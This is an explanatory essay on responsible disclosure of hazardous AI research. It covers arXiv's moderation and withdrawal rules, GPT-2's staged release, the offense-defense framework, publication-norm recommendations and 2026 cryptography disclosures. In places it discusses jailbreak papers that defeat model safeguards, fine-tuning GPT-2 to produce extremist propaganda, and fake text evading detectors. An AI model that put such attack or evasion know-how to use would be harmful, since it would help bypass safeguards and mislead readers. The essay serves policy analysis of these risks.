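# Publishing hazardous AI research on arXiv: information hazards and responsible disclosure

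## What does arXiv check before it posts a paper, and why does that matter for hazardous research?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository where scientists post their papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote the first version in 1991 to automate an email list that string theorists used for swapping drafts, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). It now covers eight fields, computer science among them, and by March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions, according to its running tally, *Monthly Submissions*. Much of the world's AI research appears there first.

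A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, in which a journal or conference has other specialists examine a paper before accepting it. Fast release does little harm when a paper is about galaxies, but it is harder to judge for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a paper might describe a new jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer can use the paper to fix the model, but until then anyone else can use it to misuse the model.

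In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the information hazard, or infohazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished the hazard of specific data, such as a pathogen's genome, from the hazard of a bare idea, which a capable reader can develop without being given the details. Peer reviewers look for errors, but a correct paper can be more hazardous than a flawed one, so reviewing a paper for quality does not establish how hazardous it is.

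Some organisations judge for themselves whether their research is too hazardous to release, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. An academic with a finished manuscript and an arXiv account can publish without anyone else making that judgement.

### From upload to announcement

First-time authors in a field generally need an endorsement from someone who already publishes there. The author then uploads the paper and chooses a subject category and a licence. Before arXiv makes the paper public, moderators check that it is scholarly, on topic and in proper form. They are volunteers with the highest degree in their subject, normally a doctorate. arXiv tells authors that moderation is not peer review and that moderators will not give feedback.

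For most papers, the moderator only skims the title and abstract, often recognises the names, and lets the work through. "We rely on trust," Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. Authors with a clean record can usually expect their next paper to pass, while newcomers face more scrutiny. A smaller fraction of papers goes on hold because they may belong in another category, fall outside arXiv's scope or contain something odd.

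Papers that clear moderation go public on a fixed timetable, which arXiv sets out in *Availability of submissions*. Papers that arrive by 14:00 US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday appear at 20:00 the same day. Papers that arrive after that time on Thursday wait until Sunday, and those that arrive after it on Friday wait until Monday. Apart from holidays and moderators' holds, publication therefore takes between six hours and a little over three days. Before publication, the author can delete the paper or pull it back for changes.

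### The grounds for declining a paper

arXiv publishes a list of reasons for which it may turn a submission away. Some concern form: missing or careless sections, poor references, unprofessional language, the wrong file format. Others concern substance. Moderators may decline work that lacks originality, novelty or significance, that contains falsified or plagiarised material, or that misrepresents its data or its authors' affiliations. Course projects, research proposals, news and political material can fail because they are not original research. arXiv also turns away subjects it does not cover, asks authors to merge near-duplicate papers, and refuses work that the submitter has no legal right to license.

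These grounds do not include risk of misuse, and arXiv does not ask authors whether their findings could help an attacker or whether they have warned anybody. It does consider one kind of harm to readers, offence, and may decline or remove papers whose images are likely to shock. It also cautions authors about obscenity and violence.

arXiv says the list is not exhaustive and reserves the right to decline or remove any content, so it could refuse a paper that contained a working attack. But it has published no standard for doing so that authors could plan around or moderators could apply. A moderator who glanced at the title and abstract would often miss the problem anyway. Readers can learn from the abstract that an attack exists, but the details they need to repeat it tend to be in the methods, the appendix, or the accompanying code, data, prompts or model weights. Authors often host these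 accompanying files on other sites.

### What withdrawal leaves in place

An author can withdraw a paper after it is announced, but this doesn't remove the original. *Withdrawing an article* explains that a withdrawal creates a new version, which displays a reason and offers no download. Every earlier version stays in the submission history with its full text, two clicks from the withdrawn page. Replacing the paper with a redacted version doesn't remove the original either, since *To replace an article* warns authors that previous versions remain publicly available.

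arXiv considers requests for true removal only where the submitter lacked the legal right to agree to the licence. It may withdraw a paper that violates its policies, and its general power to remove content would presumably cover a dangerous one, though an author has no entitlement to that. The permanence is deliberate. arXiv describes itself in *Submission Version Availability* as a historical collection, in which old versions help to settle who had an idea first. It has also signed agreements with two outside digital preservation services.

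Copies spread beyond arXiv too. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) assembled a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers to study why scientists retract their work. For a subset, they released scripts that produce the full text in machine-readable form. The dataset also shows that withdrawing a paper does little to hide its contents.

Unlike arXiv, the Open Science Framework, a general research repository, takes down the content of a withdrawn preprint and keeps only basic details such as the title and authors, according to its help page *Withdrawing a Preprint*. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, is closer to arXiv and rules out removal except under extraordinary circumstances, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

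Software security has a routine, called coordinated or responsible disclosure, for handling information that nobody can take back once it is public. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor confirms the flaw and works on a fix while the two sides agree on a publication date. Ideally, the vendor releases the fix before the researcher publishes. The customary delay is about 90 days, a figure that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, did much to establish. The researcher normally publishes at the deadline even if the vendor has fixed nothing, because otherwise a slow vendor could delay publication indefinitely.

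arXiv has no part in this routine. An author who wants to give an AI company 90 days must count them off before clicking submit, because arXiv's own delay may last only until the evening. Conference ethics rules may raise the question of disclosure later, but by then the preprint can have been public for months.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

arXiv has tightened its rules repeatedly since late 2025, without touching on misuse. The first change concerned computer science. Review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. 404 Media, which covered the change as a response to AI-generated papers, first implied a broader ban and then corrected its story: ordinary research papers remain exempt. For hazardous work this has an odd result. A survey of known attacks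 needs peer review before it can appear, and the paper that introduces a new attack does not.

In January 2026 arXiv stopped endorsing new authors on the basis of an institutional email address alone. In May Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as citations of papers that do not exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). A moderator must confirm each documented case before arXiv imposes the ban, and authors can appeal, according to heise, a German technology outlet.

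Accounts differ slightly on what follows the ban. Dietterich said that later papers must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv will ask for this "in a number of cases", and that the condition typically ends after three such papers. CERN Courier described the ban as enforcement of existing policy, not a new rule. arXiv's written moderation policy supports that description, since it makes every author responsible for a paper's whole contents, however the authors produced them, but it does not set out the one-year penalty.

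On July 1, 2026, arXiv left Cornell University after 25 years and became an independent nonprofit. Its leaders had told Physics Today (2026) that they had no plans to change its central mission. Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's blog that three philanthropic funders had committed $17.2 million over three to five years, partly for technical work on managing AI-generated content.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv's latest rule has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026)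 pointed out. Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

These measures all target careless papers or excessive submissions. A careful, original and correct paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards would pass all of them if its author submitted only twice a year.

### How bioRxiv compares

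bioRxiv does look for danger. Its screening covers material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, alongside plagiarism and non-scientific content. How much such a screen catches is another matter, and Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, went looking for what had passed through it.

They collected 52,713 English-language preprints that bioRxiv had posted in 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. A keyword filter searched these for the names of dangerous agents, technical protocols and policy terms, drawn from US government rules and the control list of the Australia Group, an export-control forum. That left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work showed how a pathogen might infect new hosts. The model scored each paper three times, and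 the team flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

That is 23% of a group that the filter had already selected for suspicious vocabulary. If the other 1,361 papers were flagged at the same rate, roughly 1% of all the preprints would be flagged. A flag also doesn't establish that a paper is dangerous. One flagged preprint dealt with how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, which public health researchers have good reason to study. Sharma and colleagues say that they measured the availability of information, not anyone's ability to use it.

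The scores are also shaky. No large panel of human experts checked them. When the team gave the same papers to a second model, gpt-oss:120b, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model is used. Across repeated runs, GPT-4.1's scores were consistent enough for exploratory conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria. The pipeline also used only titles and abstracts, not the methods sections, where a usable protocol would be.

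Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv papers to check that the model did not flag everything. The papers averaged 0.001, which confirmed that it did not. This low average is not evidence that AI papers are harmless, because the criteria concerned pathogens, immunity and weaponisation of biological agents. A paper with a complete recipe for disabling a chatbot's safeguards would have scored close to zero.

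### Should arXiv screen for misuse?

The best argument for screening is that neither a paper's author nor a later reviewer can recall it once it is out, so a check before announcement is worth more than any number afterwards. arXiv's standing in computer science strengthens the argument. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science and AI arXiv is arguably displacing journals and conferences, and that a paper there can confer status by itself. Where that happens, no later check catches what arXiv lets through. arXiv also has some of the tools for screening already, since it runs software that flags suspect papers and can put any submission on hold.

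The obvious objection to screening for hazardous research is the extra work for staff, though this may not be decisive. A filter that flagged 1% of October's submissions would have sent about 420 papers to a human reader. That seems manageable next to 9,000 support tickets a month, but appeals would add to the work. Richardson raised the same worry about the AI-text ban, since staff must judge each case and answer each challenge, and selective enforcement deters few people. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growth in held papers already puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers.

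Expertise is the harder problem, because AI has no settled equivalent of the official lists of agents and techniques that the biology filter used. A machine-learning moderator can tell within minutes whether a paper belongs in machine learning, but to judge whether it gives attackers something new, they would need to know which deployed systems it affects, what is already public and whether the companies concerned have a fix. An AI filter would also flag defensive papers as readily as reckless ones, because both describe attacks.

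An author whose paper arXiv refuses can easily post it elsewhere. When arXiv stopped accepting unreviewed computer science surveys, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to deposit theirs there and receive a permanent identifier immediately. Personal websites and code-sharing platforms have even fewer requirements. A refusal might also draw attention to the paper if its author complains publicly that arXiv found it too dangerous to post. Screening could still help, because many authors may not have considered the hazards of their papers, and a moderator's query could reach them before the paper is posted. It would do far less to stop an author who is determined to publish.

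Sharma and colleagues propose a lighter check for preprint servers, in which authors declare dual-use content themselves by ticking checkboxes and editors get no veto. This would take arXiv little effort and might prompt some authors to pause. The precedent is discouraging, however. Between 2017 and 2019, several journals piloted a reporting framework that required authors to disclose any dual-use oversight in a free-text box, and Sharma and colleagues report that the answers did not capture how anyone had assessed the risk.

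## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 test, and what did it show?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening with several paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Alongside the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest version. It withheld the larger versions' weights, the dataset and the training code.

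OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, fake social media posts or phishing emails. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

### The paper and the weights

The GPT-2 paper appears never to have been on arXiv. OpenAI linked to it from the announcement and seems to have hosted it on its own site, and researchers who give arXiv numbers for similar papers give none for this one. Posting it on arXiv would have made little difference, because OpenAI was content for everyone to read the paper. It was worried about the artefacts that authors can release alongside a paper, such as weights, code and data.

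Someone with the weights can run the model the same day. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on interviews with the people involved, explains that anyone with only the paper must first rebuild the model, which takes code, data and computing power. The data came from public web pages. Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate who tried to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need". Computing power was the main obstacle. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, estimated that a month's training would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the weights therefore imposed a cost that would deter a hobbyist but not a government.

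### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI called its approach "staged release", in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and reviews the effects of each before releasing the next. OpenAI released the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (124M) in February, 355M in May, 774M in August and the full 1.5B on November 5. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers. OpenAI first labelled the two smallest versions 117M and 345M, and older accounts still use those figures.

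Shevlane describes the release as an experiment in which OpenAI wanted to learn from the small models how people might misuse the large one, and to try out a new way of publishing. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing," because if norms did not start to change while models were fairly harmless, they would not be ready when it mattered. In January, Google researchers had mentioned the prospect of generating realistic long articles, and OpenAI's staff also wanted to frame the debate before another company released a similar model in the usual way.

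### What OpenAI and its partners found

Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their first study, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 outputs. In August, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious.

The Cornell team then asked people to rate the credibility of the three larger models' output out of 10. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. OpenAI's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes a survey with 200 respondents per model and a single news prompt, in which the gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI treated the small gap as a reason to release the 1.5B model, since anyone who wanted to fake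 news already had the 774M model, which was nearly as convincing.

That argument is reasonable but narrow. Even if readers found a larger model's articles no more credible, the model might produce usable text more often and so reduce a propagandist's work. A test with one news prompt cannot measure that. Judging each release only against the previous one is also risky, because a developer could reach a very capable model through a series of small steps.

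OpenAI also trained a detector to distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing, and it detected about 95% of the full model's text. The test used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 synthetic ones, but on most websites in 2019 synthetic text would have been far rarer. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are synthetic, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. If it were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of post, it would flag about 110 posts, and only about ten would be human. OpenAI thought a deployed detector would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

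Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether GPT-2 could be used to produce extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower set of texts, to write from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for these ideologies, which established that extremists could use GPT-2 for this purpose. The test did not establish that any of them wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

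In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Who waited and who did not

A delay like this works only if everyone else who can build the model also withholds it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several companies followed its lead. Hugging Face, which normally shares its models, said it would not release a bigger version until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. A senior OpenAI employee attributed Nvidia's decision to withhold the weights to fear of bad publicity.

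Leahy was harder to persuade. In June he announced that he had replicated the full model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, explained the risk of disinformation to him in more detail, without fully convincing him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that although GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, the field needed a norm of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

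In August, two graduate students at Brown University put their own 1.5B model online, where anyone could download it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, valued the computing at about $50,000 and noted that the students had no previous experience with language models. Google had provided the computing for free, as it had for Leahy. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers that showed off its chips. In September, the software company Salesforce released a 1.6B model. Neither group talked to OpenAI's policy team before releasing its model.

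Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a model like the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for about four to seven months. By November, the last stage protected very little. A senior OpenAI employee admitted that the copies of GPT-2 had contributed to the decision to release the full model, while OpenAI said publicly that it had completed the plan so that other developers would have a test case of the whole process.

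### The critics and OpenAI's defenders

Many academics who worked on language models thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to generate hype, according to Howard, who disagreed with them about its importance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while refusing access to academics, and that it had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. The charge of hype is difficult for any laboratory to avoid, because calling a model newly dangerous implies that it is a breakthrough. The complaint about evidence was fair in February. OpenAI's partners later supplied some evidence, but OpenAI should have had it before deciding to withhold the model.

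EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, because no vendor could patch society against fake news and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. OpenAI's later switch to staged release partly answered this objection, since it now planned to release the full model eventually. Howard found the comparison with security more useful, because a warning gives people time to prepare even when there is no patch. But he also noted that a foreign power could afford to build its own GPT-2 for a disinformation campaign, while many of the people trying to counter it could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

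The two sides disagreed most directly over whether public awareness is enough of a defence. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did limited damage because everyone knows people can fake photographs. Zhang also argued that other researchers need open code and models to check extraordinary results, although he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that people rely on written and spoken language far more than on images for information. Readers who know that fake comments exist still cannot tell which ones are fake, so large numbers of them could make the public seem to agree. Zelikman expected someone to replicate the model within months, but thought withholding it was worthwhile as practice on a case where the stakes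 were low.

OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce its work, but argued that withholding the model reduced the number of organisations that could do so at first and gave everyone more time for discussion. Vanya Cohen, the other Brown student, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that the policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI gave researchers a large set of GPT-2's outputs to study, but only selected partners received the full model.

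The team behind Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news, at first withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. This gave more people a chance to work on defences, but the checks were weak. The lead author told Shevlane that he searched for each applicant's name on Google.

### What could the trial have shown?

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model on the first day. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, since people who run disinformation campaigns have good reason to hide their tools.

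The Brown students accidentally provided a partial comparison, because their model was public for more than ten weeks before OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI still reported no clear misuse. This is weak evidence that the danger was small, since ten weeks is a short time and OpenAI could see only part of what people did with such models. The trial gave better evidence that one laboratory's request could influence several companies for months, but could not bind everyone once a copy could be made for about $50,000.

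Clark had told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. By 2024 he had moved to Anthropic and was more doubtful. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark also thought that using imagined future risks to justify present policy was a big problem. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 by then.

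### What became of staged release

Later releases depended more on who could use a model than on its size. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online interface, so people could use the model without having a copy of it. GPT-3 was also far more expensive to train, so students were less likely to replicate it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

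Controlled access fails if the model's weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

By 2026 the main concern had shifted from fake news to hacking, and the US government had become involved. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. In June it took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that on June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure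 providers". The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. But OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", and it expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

EFF's objection to the term "responsible disclosure" is weaker here than it was in 2019, because software flaws have vendors who can fix them, and defenders who get a model first can use it to find flaws before attackers do. Laboratories have continued to restrict models since June. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google said on September 30 it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

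## When does publication do more harm than good, and who should decide?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether a hazardous paper helps attackers more than defenders. It responded to the debate over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their reasoning from software security.

### Who gains from a paper?

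A paper does little to help attackers who would have discovered its contents themselves or heard of them from other attackers. It also does little to help those who never read research, would not understand it, or lack the money and skill to turn it into a working attack. Attackers can sometimes exploit defensive research too, since the design of a detector shows them what to evade.

Publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new scientific idea helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

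The same two factors apply to defenders, who may also know about a problem already or be unable to act on it. Three more factors affect only them:

- how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem
- whether a good solution exists, which is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system or the attack is hard to detect
- how easily the solution can spread, since a website's owner can change its code in one place but millions of people rarely change their habits

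Authors often justify publishing by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is reasonable, because if every team relies on the argument, no team waits. But a single author cannot decide for the field. If a rival is certain to publish next month, an author who holds back loses the credit and protects the public for only a month. Restraint makes more sense when others are likely to hold back too, which is a reason for researchers to agree on norms.

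The framework does not weight its factors, so two people can apply it to the same paper and disagree. It also deals only with deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why software security is a poor guide

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, at least after the vendor has had time to respond. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw without the publication, so keeping it secret achieves less.

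Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to fix because it exploits how people deal with each other. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. No software update can change that habit, and it is too useful to give up. Software that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The team behind Grover, the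 fake-news model, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless it retrained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They relied on reasoning and examples and did not measure the effects of actual papers. Their examples also reflect the worries of 2019. For an AI system that finds software flaws, the balance of harm and benefit from publication is closer to that of ordinary software security. Jailbreaks are somewhere in between, because a company can change a chatbot it hosts but cannot update copies of a model people have already downloaded.

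### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Even if everyone agreed on how a paper's benefits compare with its harms, they would still have to decide how to release it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separated what a team releases from when and to whom. For example, a team could publish its finding at once, publish its code after a fix, and share its weights only with vetted researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya also asked which circumstances call for which kind of release, what process should govern the choice, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it all.

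They traced disagreements about openness to differing beliefs about whether misuse is a greater danger than leaving a few wealthy groups in control of AI, whether restricting release works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Connor Leahy had decided to keep his copy of GPT-2 private because he believed such systems were coming soon.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, discussed these questions with OpenAI and others at a dinner in 2019, after the GPT-2 announcement. It then worked with OpenAI on publication norms. Over two years it held workshops and studied how biosecurity and cybersecurity handle dangerous research. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on May 6, 2021, made six recommendations to three groups.

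Two of the recommendations are for individual researchers. The first is to report more in their papers: what the work contributes, why they did it, its possible effects once others use it, and how much computing power it took. The computing figure helps readers judge who could copy the work, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy it estimate the resources they would need. The second is to make it normal to discuss consequences, for instance by holding seminars and consulting colleagues in other disciplines.

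Another two recommendations are for research leaders, such as managers and professors who run laboratories. The first is to review possible consequences early, ideally while a project is still an idea and easy to change. The second is to commend researchers who point out risks, because they may otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing funding, having a paper rejected, or letting a rival publish first during a long review.

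For conferences and journals, the fifth recommendation is that peer reviewers judge how well authors have engaged with the consequences of their work. The sixth is that a separate panel with a wider range of expertise, rather than the reviewers, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The panel could ask authors to redact details, release the work in stages or share code only with vetted people. In serious cases, the conference or journal could withhold the paper.

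The Partnership also proposed that the amount of reflection be proportional to a paper's contribution. A paper that slightly improves face recognition could cite an earlier discussion of surveillance and add a sentence or two, while a paper reporting a breakthrough would include much more. This spares researchers from repeating the same warnings, but the Partnership concedes in a footnote that even a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point. It leaves such cases to the separate panel. It also notes that the rule might tempt researchers to play down their contribution.

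The white paper acknowledges other risks in its proposals. The extra work takes time from researchers and from already overstretched reviewers. Clumsy rules could cause resentment, and a completed review could make people think they had found every danger. Researchers might avoid basic science that has no obvious benefit to society, and people from different cultures may disagree about what counts as harm. Authors might also hide serious risks if admitting them led to rejection, so the Partnership advises panels not to rely only on what authors disclose. A detailed discussion of misuse could itself be an infohazard, since it might give attackers a "roadmap". The Partnership therefore proposes letting reviewers read the full discussion and redacting parts of it before publication.

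### How far the recommendations reach

A conference panel can ask for a redaction, but if the authors have already posted the paper on arXiv, the unredacted version stays there. The Partnership knew that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. It counted preprints and blog posts as publication and encouraged their authors to report consequences voluntarily. Voluntary reporting only helps with careful authors.

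The advice to research leaders is more useful for preprints, because a supervisor or employer can raise a concern before anyone uploads the paper. But in 2021 universities generally had no process for this. Their ethics boards mostly protect experiment participants, not people the results might affect later. Some companies reviewed their research internally but rarely published the details. Conferences can still influence preprints indirectly, because researchers need accepted papers to get jobs and grants. An author who expects reviewers to ask about disclosure has a reason to warn the affected company before posting the preprint.

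NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had already tried something like the fifth recommendation. In 2020 it required authors to include a "broader impact statement". Some authors found the term confusing, because the US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" to mean a project's benefits. They explained how their research would help society, while others thought NeurIPS wanted only the harms. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked about "negative societal impacts" alongside reproducibility and research ethics. The new wording was clearer, but a checklist is easier than a written statement to complete without much thought.

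The Partnership called its recommendations a first step and said it would revise them. Its later work moved towards products, and in 2023 it published guidance for companies that deploy large AI models. The guidance fills an important gap but is of little use to an academic deciding whether to post a paper.

### Safety as an excuse for secrecy

If organisations can withhold research for safety reasons, they can also use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned of this in 2019 and argued that well-established processes and institutions should govern decisions about withholding research. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that real concern about consequences is hard to distinguish from an effort to protect valuable technology.

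Commercial secrecy has since become more common. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An embargo might happen to keep a dangerous method away from attackers, but outsiders cannot tell why the company withheld a paper they haven't seen. Secrecy has a drawback even when the safety reasons for it are sincere, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, open publication lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

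A laboratory could reduce suspicion by showing its work to independent experts and letting them say publicly whether the danger is real. Anthropic did something close to this in November 2026.

### Two disclosures about cryptography

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that should take attackers too long to solve. Governments and companies are now moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist future quantum computers. Several of the new US standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices.

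On November 16, Anthropic shared new results about lattices with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic published the results on November 30, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. It concluded that the main result, a new quantum attack, falls far short of breaking the US standards. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a large quantum computer. The attack becomes relatively more efficient as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that dimension fixed and gain strength in another way.

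By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, this was a good result to publish, because defenders could act on it and attackers could not use it. CIRG advised organisations to choose the highest security level their systems can support, and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. CIRG also expects others to improve the attack soon, and publication will help them. But defenders can start to diversify now, while an attacker would need both a much better method and a large quantum computer.

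The advance briefings were hard to keep secret. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers who knew of the work, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title to prove later that he had known it. Someone then used AI models to guess titles until one matched. This leak did little harm because the paper was about to appear anyway, but a similar leak could do more harm if the paper described a usable attack.

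AI companies treated another set of findings very differently. On December 2 the US government said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. It said there was no immediate, widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and had promptly told the government. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, what methods they had used, or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

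The factors give a reasonable case for withholding the methods. The new standards do not share these weaknesses, but adoption is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, and even they don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. The situation is more like the master-key locks than an ordinary software flaw. Most organisations can also replace the affected cryptography without knowing the method, as long as they know that there is a problem and which systems to replace first.

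Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of solid information has caused panic and could lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade that takes important systems down. Experts guessed anyway, and one cryptographer inferred a likely target from the algorithms that the government's guidance singled out. Officially naming the algorithms would give attackers some help, but probably less than it would have before the guesses became public.

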